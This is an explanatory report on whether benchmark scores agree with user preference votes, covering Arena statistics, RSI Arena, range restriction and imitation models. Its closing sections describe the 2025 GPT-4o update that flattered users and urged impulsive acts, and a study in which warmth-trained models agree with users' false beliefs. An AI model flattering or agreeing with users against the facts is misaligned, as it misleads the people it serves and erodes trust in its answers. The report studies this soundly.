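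There is some evidence that correct answers differ in informative ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment that used only correct solutions to questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared 16 newer models' solutions with those of older models of known ability, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. When every score is perfect, the best guess from the scores alone is that every newer model has the older models' average ability. That guess had 5.3 times the squared error of the predictions based on comparisons. Marking each solution separately didn't clearly improve on it.

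However, those comparisons predicted problem-solving ability, not what chat users like. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, which chat users may not see, and removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference. The method was also unreliable on earlier periods, where it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten tests on mathematics and science.

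### What 400 votes can establish

Suppose model A wins 240 of 400 votes, excluding ties. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400} \approx 0.0245$, so the 60% win rate has a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points. If users had no preference between the models, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 samples of 400 votes. Users therefore almost certainly prefer A, but the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 65%, which is a gap of 36 to 106 points on Arena's rating scale.

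Close contests take many more votes. Telling a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 votes, and telling 51% from an even split takes about 9,600. Ties reduce the number of usable votes. If only 64% of voters pick a winner, 400 visits to the site yield 256, and the margin of error on a 60% win rate grows to 6 points.

This arithmetic also treats every vote as independent, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If 20 people cast 20 votes each, and the correlation between any two votes by the same person is 0.1, the 400 votes carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 8 points. Chen and colleagues found that the busiest 1% of Arena voters cast 22% of the votes they analyzed. Votes can also shift together for a week at a time, for instance because of news or a change to the site. Allowing for these weekly shifts raised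 the standard error of their main result from 0.07 to 0.18.

Even tens of thousands of votes may not separate the top two models on a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In those two votes, the second-placed version had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

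In the Bradley–Terry calculation, a surprising result has a large influence. Each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its rating up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9.

Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the most damaging votes, so their result doesn't mean that removing two random votes would change the ranking. It does mean that the top two ratings were almost equal, so a user can learn very little from their order. In the same check on 109,892 professional basketball games, it took only 17 removals to change the top team. In the human votes on MT-bench, where the leading models were further apart, it took 92 removals out of 3,355 votes.

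### Wrong answer keys and scores near the ceiling

Some MMLU questions have no right answer, and others have the wrong one in the key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. In one of them, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

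Wrong answer keys shrink the gap between a strong model and a weak one. When the key is wrong, a model that picks the correct answer loses the point, while a model that picks at random among the other three options gets it a third of the time. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, the gap is multiplied by $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}e$. Even if all of the 6.49% were wrong keys, a true gap of 5 points would shrink only to 4.6. In Virology, where about a third of the keys are wrong, a 10-point gap would shrink to 5.6.

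Flawed questions explain little of why two chat models have similar MMLU scores overall, but they matter more at the top of the scale. A model that scores 92% gets 8% of the questions wrong, and flawed questions could account for most of those errors.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the flawed questions changes the ranking of models. In Virology, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th to first. That comparison is misleading because the model ranked 16th in a longer list of models and first in a list of ten. It also rests on only 43 sound questions out of the 100 sampled. The ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly (86% to 93%), and a difference of three questions could easily be due to chance.

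Models also have less room to differ as their scores approach the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU, and that developers of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report MMLU scores.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for *saturation*, defined as the point where the top models are near the highest score reached and the test can no longer reliably tell them apart. Their index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error, so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks,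 including 14 where it was very high.

The index is stricter than ordinary statistics on large tests, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. They did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. A 14,000-question test counts as having about 118 questions. If the best model scored 92% on it and the fifth-best 91%, the index would be 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. By the ordinary formula, that one-point gap is three standard errors, so it is probably real. When they used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on a judgment about which gaps are large enough to matter.

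### Right once or right every time

An average score can also hide how often a model fails on something it usually gets right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one recent model had answered incorrectly. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers estimated how often it would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

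| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Someone who uses an assistant for the same kind of task every day will care about the second number, which standard benchmarks don't report.

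If each of 16 tries had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

Requiring consistency widened the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 points to 29.4, but it also increased the margin of error from about 3 points to about 9, so the evidence that one is better didn't become four times stronger.

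These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary chats. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models had answered them incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image. People working alone and without tools got 91% of the 136 original questions right, so the best models already do better than one person on a single try.

### Voters' standards rise over time

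The standard behind votes also changes, because Arena voters rejected both answers from the same models more often over time. To rule out changes in the models themselves, Chen and colleagues used only models that couldn't have changed, because the developer had either published a dated, fixed version or made the parameters public. In all 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

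Accounting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 points to 1.63, so harder prompts explain little of it. Even on easy, single-question English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month. A change in who votes doesn't explain it either, because among the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. However, the site's log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people. The log also contains no prompt text, so nobody can check how people judged identical prompts at different times.

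Chen and colleagues' explanation is that voters pick whichever answer seems better, but reject both if even the better one falls below a threshold. As voters get used to better models, their threshold rises, or they look more closely and notice more flaws. Either change would produce more rejections without changing which answer is better, which fits the stronger model's steady share of the votes that picked a winner in 2024. The data don't show which change occurred. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by several points, based on a small number of early votes.

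The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of progress. A typical model on the site from August 2024 would have won about 78% of comparisons with a typical one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period. Rejection rates for individual models were also misleading. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, 17 appeared to get worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this false decline by subtracting the monthly change they measured on other unchanged models, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

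If voters' standards rise, rating gaps can also shrink when the formula counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose voters pick a winner in 66 of 100 comparisons and choose the stronger model in 44 of them. If each tie counts as half a win, the stronger model has a 61% win rate and leads by 78 rating points. Now suppose voters become pickier and choose a winner in only 51 comparisons, a drop about as large as the one during 2024. If those who choose still prefer the stronger model two to one, it wins 34 comparisons and its lead falls to 60 points.

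## Across many models, do test scores and user votes agree?

Studies that compare test scores with people's preferences across several models report anything from near-perfect agreement to none. Scores and preferences tend to agree when the models differ widely in ability, and much less when their abilities are similar. Even when the models differ widely, scores may not match preferences if the test measures a skill that rarely comes up when people vote.

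### Four sizes of one chat model

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) found the strongest agreement between test scores and human judgments, in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They ran four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on standard tests. They counted each MMLU subject and each BIG-Bench Hard task separately, which gave 160 scores per model. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single-turn exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The requests included a recipe for minestrone and a friendlier wording for a message telling someone to stop parking in the writer's space. At least three people rated each comparison from 1 to 7.

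Most of the 160 scores correlated strongly with people's judgments. MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology and BIG-Bench Hard's word-sorting task were among the best predictors. But most scores had no correlation with people's judgments of open question answering or of language assistance, the category that includes the parking message. The correlation was negative for safety and for prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety tests are poor.

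Eleven thousand comparisons make each model's average rating precise, but the correlations still rest on only four points. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ models, the usual test of significance uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With four models, $t$ has to exceed 4.30, which requires a correlation above 0.95. If two measures are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely in a sample of four, so one in five such samples would give a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8.

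Having only four models limits what some of the paper's more detailed findings can show. Schaeffer and colleagues divided people's judgments into 55 categories and found that every category correlated with some tests, positively or negatively. But with four models, about eight of 160 unrelated tests would have correlations above 0.95 or below -0.95 by chance. They also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but four models can't produce more than three, whatever the tests measure.

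Chance is an unlikely explanation for the main result, though, since so many tests show the same pattern. Model size is a simpler explanation. The four models had nearly the same training, and larger models usually know more, reason better and write better. Any test on which scores rise with size will therefore correlate with any judgment that also improves with size. If so, the 8,800 correlations mostly repeat the finding that the larger Llama 2 models did better on tests and also pleased people more.

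Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted people's ratings of each of the four models from its test scores, using a formula fitted to the other three. The predictions were close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into so few models. When four models improve steadily with size, even a guess halfway between the ratings of the next smaller and next larger models would often be close.

The study gives good evidence that tests can help in choosing between sizes of the same chat model. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they gave four base models identical fine-tuning. Neither result covers models that differ in how their developers trained them to answer.

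### Ten assistants from one base model

*RSI Arena*, from October 2026, covers the opposite case. Its organisers gave the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA to ten AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks. Each agent had six days to turn the model into the best assistant it could, choosing its own data and training methods. All ten used supervised fine-tuning, and six added preference optimization. Because the assistants shared a base model, differences between them came from fine-tuning and settings such as the system prompt.

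The organisers ran the ten assistants on 20 tests, 16 of capability and four of safety. They also held a blind vote at a conference in San Francisco and online, giving voters the same choices as Arena does. For comparison, they included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version of the base model. The ratings are based on 795 votes, so most have a margin of error of about 50 points.

To combine tests with different scales, the organisers measured how far each assistant had moved from the base model's score towards NVIDIA Instruct's:

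$$\text{progress} = 100 \times \frac{\text{assistant} - \text{base model}}{\text{NVIDIA Instruct} - \text{base model}}$$

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, the base model scored 34.2% and NVIDIA Instruct scored 64.3%. The assistant trained by the agent MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 54.8%, which is 68% of the way from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's. An assistant's overall progress is the median of this percentage across the 12 capability tests on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than ten points.

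Overall progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the votes, or 0.72 with style control. With ten models, unrelated measures would exceed 0.65 in either direction only about one time in 20, so this agreement is probably real. Individual tests varied much more:

| Test | What the model has to do | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answer real users' requests; an LLM judge marks the answers | 0.95 |
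| Arena-Hard | Answer difficult requests; an LLM judge compares the answers with another model's | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Write code for research problems | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Solve varied reasoning tasks | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.26 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 0.10 |
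| HMMT 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems | −0.30 |

The MMLU-Pro figure is calculated from the published scores and ratings, and the paper reports the other seven. All votes here are without style control.

The two tests that agree most closely with the votes both use an LLM judge to assess whole answers to open requests. Some of the voters' questions also came from the collection of ChatGPT conversations that WildBench uses, because visitors could draw a question from a bank built mostly from that collection instead of writing their own.

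### One unusual assistant changes the picture

The MMLU-Pro and AIME results depend heavily on the assistant trained by Muse Spark 1.3. It scored highest of the ten on both MMLU-Pro (70.9%) and AIME (66.7%) but came ninth in the votes. Without it, MMLU-Pro's correlation with the votes rises from 0.26 to 0.60 and AIME's from 0.10 to about 0.45. Neither correlation would be statistically significant with nine models, but the results from these ten don't justify concluding that knowledge has almost nothing to do with votes.

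The AIME test measured an ability that Muse Spark's assistant had little room to use on the voting site. Muse Spark had trained the assistant on long written-out reasoning, which suits competition mathematics. The assistant's correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning, but the voting site allowed only 2,048 tokens for a whole answer. In 8.6% of the assistant's answers there, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to prompt the assistant for a final answer. Voters saw only the final answers, some of which were short or forced.

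NVIDIA Instruct scored 6.6 points lower than the Muse-trained assistant on MMLU-Pro, but its user rating was 269 points higher. That gap means it would win about 82% of votes between the two, or 71% with style control.

GPQA Diamond has the reverse problem, because it agreed with the votes partly due to answer formatting rather than scientific knowledge. The scoring program accepts an answer only if its last line is "Answer:" followed by a letter. Each assistant answered the 198 questions eight times, with the options in different orders, for a total of 1,584 answers. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview left out the required line in 1,504 of them and scored 2.3%. The Muse-trained assistant left it out in 1,335, often because it hadn't finished reasoning, and scored 10.3%.

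Of the answers the program could read, the Step-trained assistant got about 46% right and the Muse-trained one about 65%. NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0% overall. The readable answers may have been to easier questions, so these percentages probably overstate both assistants' accuracy. Still, the assistants' scores of 2.3% and 10.3% barely reflect how much science they know.

Those two assistants and the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both the lowest GPQA scores and the lowest ratings. Among the other seven, the correlation between GPQA and votes is only 0.46, compared with 0.77 overall. Part of the overall correlation more likely comes from unfinished answers than from voters rewarding scientific knowledge, because a model that doesn't finish its answers properly does badly with both the scoring program and voters.

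Assistants' ratings from user votes correlated slightly more strongly with their median answer length (rank correlation 0.78) than with benchmark progress. Among votes that picked a winner, the longer answer won 72% overall. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The DeepSeek-trained assistant had the lowest rating, and one in five of its answers was shorter than 150 characters.

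The organisers conclude that tests and votes measure different things, because most tests check one skill in a fixed format, while voters judge whole answers to their own questions. This conclusion fits the evidence, but part of the mismatch would disappear if the tests and the voting site ran the models under the same limits and the scoring programs could parse more answers.

### When ratings improved but test scores didn't

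In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant, along with the questions and both answers, and had three more days to improve the assistant. The organisers then repeated the 20 tests and held another vote. NVIDIA Instruct was the only model in both votes, so they used style control and measured improvement by how much each assistant had closed its gap to that model.

Eight of the ten assistants closed some of the gap, but the changes in their ratings had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the changes in their benchmark progress. Two assistants account for the most striking differences:

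| Assistant trained by | Change in rating gap | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 172 points better | +4 points | 61 to 508 tokens |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 68 points better | −18 points | 342 to 460 tokens |

The DeepSeek-trained assistant had been giving answers too short for most voters. Longer answers raised its rating a lot, even with style control, perhaps because they also contained more of what people had asked for. Its MMLU-Pro score also rose, from 57.9% to 62.7%, but that gain was modest compared with its move from last place to fourth.

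The MiniMax-trained assistant seems to have lost points mostly because of its answer format. It left out the "Answer:" line in 80 of its GPQA answers in the first stage and in 1,435 in the second. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, but its MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.2% to 61.0%, which would be unlikely if it had lost much of its knowledge. But it also got worse at following precise instructions, and it gave much more help with harmful requests, which the voters probably had little chance to notice.

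Longer answers don't explain every gain. The Step-trained assistant's answers stayed about the same length, yet it gained 98 points on NVIDIA Instruct. The median answer length of the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 to 305 tokens, and that assistant stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct.

The correlation of −0.19 is weak evidence that changes in scores and ratings are unrelated in general. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. Changes are also harder to measure than levels, because each includes error from two rounds of voting. The typical assistant gained 28 rating points, less than the margin of error on a single rating, and the typical change in benchmark progress was 2 points. The evidence is stronger for individual cases such as the DeepSeek-trained assistant, whose 172-point gain is much too large to be noise.

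### These tests did separate the base model from its fine-tuned versions

*RSI Arena* also bears on the original complaint that test scores hardly change when a base model becomes a chat model. NVIDIA Instruct scored more than ten points above the base model on 12 of the 16 capability tests. The ten agents' assistants scored between 54.8% and 70.9% on MMLU-Pro, at least 20 points above the base model's 34.2%. The largest MMLU gain Zheng and colleagues recorded when they trained Vicuna was 11.9 points.

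The way the organisers ran the tests probably explains much of the difference. They tested every model in a conversation format, as they would serve it to a user. The NVIDIA base model had never learned the marker that ends a turn, so it didn't stop after answering. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. This problem doesn't show up in the original MMLU procedure, which only compares the probabilities of four letters.

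A knowledge test can therefore detect the change from base model to assistant if the test requires the model to behave like an assistant. The score then reflects both knowledge and the ability to answer in the required form, so it is a better guide to usefulness but a worse measure of knowledge.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the successor to BIG-Bench Hard, barely separated even the base model from the assistants. The base model came last with 1.9, NVIDIA Instruct scored 3.7, and the ten assistants scored between 2.5 and 3.9, in an order that matched the votes fairly well. The scores are so low partly because the test combines its 23 tasks with a kind of harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. For two tasks with scores of 50 and 1, the ordinary average is 25.5 but the harmonic mean is about 2. A model that fails badly on a few tasks can therefore improve on many others with little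 effect on its total.

Users didn't vote on the base model, so the study can't show how large a difference in votes went with these differences in scores.

### Leading models in June 2026

The models at the top of a leaderboard are much closer together. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, collected public MMLU-Pro scores and the Arena ratings of 10 June 2026. Six models appear in both lists:

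| Model | MMLU-Pro (%) | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 1457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 1471 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 1434 |

The rank correlation across the six models is about 0.71, below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with so few models. The top three models on MMLU-Pro rank in reverse order on Arena. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro but trails it by 24 points on Arena.

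Both gaps are small in practice. On a test of 12,032 questions, 1.8 points means about 217 more correct answers. That difference is larger than chance would normally produce, but public scores can come from runs with different prompts and settings. With a 24-point rating gap, Arena users would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6's answer to GPT-5.5's about 53% of the time. The highest-rated of the six models would beat the lowest-rated in only 59% of comparisons.

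A lead of 1.8 points would correspond to about 8 rating points at the rate Fradkin and colleagues estimated for their index of seven tests. This is only a rough guide, because MMLU-Pro isn't the same as their index, but it suggests that a slight advantage in tone, layout or judgment could easily outweigh GPT-5.5's lead and reverse the order, even if users care about knowledge.

### Satisfaction with a product is a different measure

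Votes compare single answers or short conversations, while people who use an assistant every day also form an opinion of the whole product. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. The product ratings come from the 237 people in the second wave. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.80 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 3.51 for Gemini and 2.95 for Llama.

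Awan and colleagues describe the top three models as statistically indistinguishable despite large differences in resources and benchmark performance. But the sample was too small to show that users were equally satisfied. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the gap between Claude and Gemini.

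Satisfaction also depends on things that have little to do with the quality of the answers. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who had tried another first gave it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between the survey's best-rated and worst-rated products. The difference may partly reflect who chooses to try several assistants, or who keeps using one that disappoints them. People who strongly dislike an assistant usually stop using it, which raises the average rating among those who remain.

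Users did notice differences on particular kinds of work. For technical and analytical tasks, they rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 170 comments on frustrations, the most common complaints were invented facts (22%) and refusals or content restrictions (15%). A knowledge test is somewhat relevant to the first complaint but hardly relevant to the second. But most respondents were technology professionals or students who used AI daily, so the survey can't show what less experienced users think.

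### Why agreement falls as models become more alike

A statistical effect called *range restriction* explains much of the conflict between these studies. A correlation depends on both how strongly two measures are related and how much the compared models differ. For example, height helps predict who will win a basketball game among randomly chosen adults, but it is much less useful among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

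To see the effect in numbers, suppose that each extra point on a test adds 10 points to a model's rating on average. Everything else that voters care about also moves ratings up or down, with a standard deviation of 97 points. If the models' test scores have a standard deviation of 20, the part of the ratings linked to the test has a standard deviation of 200, and the correlation is

$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{200^2 + 97^2}} \approx 0.90.$$

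Now take a group of leading models whose test scores have a standard deviation of only 5. The part linked to the test shrinks to 50, while the rest stays at 97:

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2 + 97^2}} \approx 0.46.$$

A test point is worth exactly as much to voters as before. The correlation is lower only because the models differ less on the test and just as much on everything else. In general, if the correlation in a wide group is $r$ and the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the new correlation is

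$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

| Spread of test scores | Correlation, if 0.9 in the wide group | Correlation, if 0.7 in the wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The four Llama 2 models had close to ideal conditions for a high correlation. The largest had ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and they were trained in nearly the same way, so other differences were small. By contrast, the six leading models of June 2026 had similar MMLU-Pro scores and came from three companies that train assistants differently, so many differences besides a few points on the test could also affect users' votes.

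Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern among open models in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, though the preferences came from a reward model rather than people. The correlation between ordinary test scores and those preferences was 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters and 0.15 among those with at least 70 billion. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

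The same effect may explain part of the drop between the two stages of *RSI Arena*, where the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings without style control fell from 0.73 to 0.19. In the second stage, the weakest assistants had caught up, and the standard deviation of the ten ratings fell from 97 points to 47. For this narrower spread, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.46. The observed 0.19 is lower, but with ten models the difference could be due to chance.

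The formula counts a test point the same everywhere on the scale, which is unlikely to be right near the maximum score. Moving from 92% to 94% removes a quarter of a model's errors, while moving from 50% to 52% removes only 4%. Two leading models may therefore differ more in ability than their scores suggest, and a harder test could separate their scores again.

### Range restriction doesn't explain every mismatch

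Some tests fail to predict preferences even when scores vary widely. AIME scores in *RSI Arena* ranged from 0% to 66.7%, but their correlation with the votes was only 0.10. The FLAN-trained models in the QLoRA experiments had high MMLU scores and very low chat scores, a difference too large for a narrow range of scores to explain. In these cases, the training that raised test scores didn't make people or judges like the answers more, and sometimes made them like the answers less.

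Whether test scores agree with user votes can depend heavily on the choice of test. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models' scores on Basque, English and Spanish tests with users' votes on their Basque answers on a voting site. Average scores on the Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes. On average, English tests had a positive but non-significant correlation, and Spanish tests had none. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque tended to make it worse in the other languages. Tests that people wrote in Basque, rather than translated from English, were among the best predictors of the votes.

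## Can users prefer a model that is no better, or worse?

When test scores and user votes disagree, the test scores are sometimes correct. People have liked models whose scores stayed flat because the models had learned little new, and at least one model that its developer withdrew within days.

Users may vote for a model that is no better, or worse, because they can't check the facts and choose a wrong answer that looks right. They may also like a model's style enough to choose it even if someone pointed out the errors. Or a developer may game the vote by training a special model for it or publishing only the best of many results. The remedy depends on the cause. Expert voters would catch more errors, for example, but that would change little if people choose a model for its style.

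### Models that copied ChatGPT's manner

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examines a cheap way of building chat models that was popular in early 2023. A developer collects answers from a commercial model and fine-tunes an open base model to imitate them, as the makers of Vicuna and Alpaca did.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared these imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, and preferred ChatGPT's in the other 30% or so. Because the 70% includes ties, it doesn't show that the imitation models won most of the comparisons.

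But imitating ChatGPT's conversations didn't improve scores on MMLU, on programming tasks or on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Larger training sets sometimes lowered the scores and hardly changed the workers' ratings. Using a larger base model improved both the scores and the ratings.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried copying ChatGPT on a single task. Starting from ten sample questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the style of Natural Questions, each with an answer of a few words, and trained LLaMA on those alone. This worked much better:

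| Training | Natural Questions score, 7B | Natural Questions score, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13B base model and ChatGPT. Some of this gain may come from the format of the answers, because the test counts exact matches and the narrow training taught the model to give very short answers.

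Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did find MMLU gains from similar training, so imitation may teach more than Gudibande and colleagues concluded. But even Vicuna-13B still scored far below GPT-3.5-turbo.

The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

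In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model answer a question about how a machine learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one called REINFORCE. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation's is wrong throughout. A reader who doesn't know the field would struggle to tell them apart.

Imitation training may even encourage such errors. Gudibande and colleagues cite an argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that training a base model to imitate answers containing facts it never learned teaches it to guess.

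The ratings were most likely high because the crowd workers didn't check facts. Nobody was trying to manipulate the ratings. The researchers had already removed programming prompts and prompts in other languages, which the workers couldn't review reliably, but errors still got through. The workers never learned which answers were wrong, so the study can't show how many would have kept their choice because they liked the presentation. Some of their approval was deserved, because the imitation models stayed on task and produced less toxic text than the base models, which often ignored instructions.

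### The GPT-4o update that users liked at first

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had generally done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't name sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release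 measured sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable test results against a few people's unease. It relied on the results and began the release on 24 April, then started restoring the old version on 28 April. It later called the decision to release a mistake and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

Users' ratings had also helped cause the problem, because the update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing the model on users' approval couldn't reveal the fault, because the training had increased that approval.

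Checking facts would have caught only part of this. If someone describes a rash plan and the model calls it brave, the response may contain no false statement. Users seem to have valued the agreement itself, which fits the early Arena votes, where people favoured support for their own views above every other property. Rewarding a model for winning users' approval can have the same effect as gaming a vote, though nobody at OpenAI was trying to cheat.

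Users' preferences can also change over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes. Compliments may please someone at first but become tiresome or harmful over weeks. But OpenAI published no figures on the early approval or the later complaints. It withdrew the model because the model's behaviour fell short of the company's standards, so the episode doesn't establish that most users had turned against it.

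### What training for warmth did to accuracy

A controlled experiment shows that changing a model's manner can reduce its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from shared conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing the content. They fine-tuned five chat models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. Then they asked the models factual questions as ordinary user messages.

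| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 4.9 points |

Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points across all questions. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

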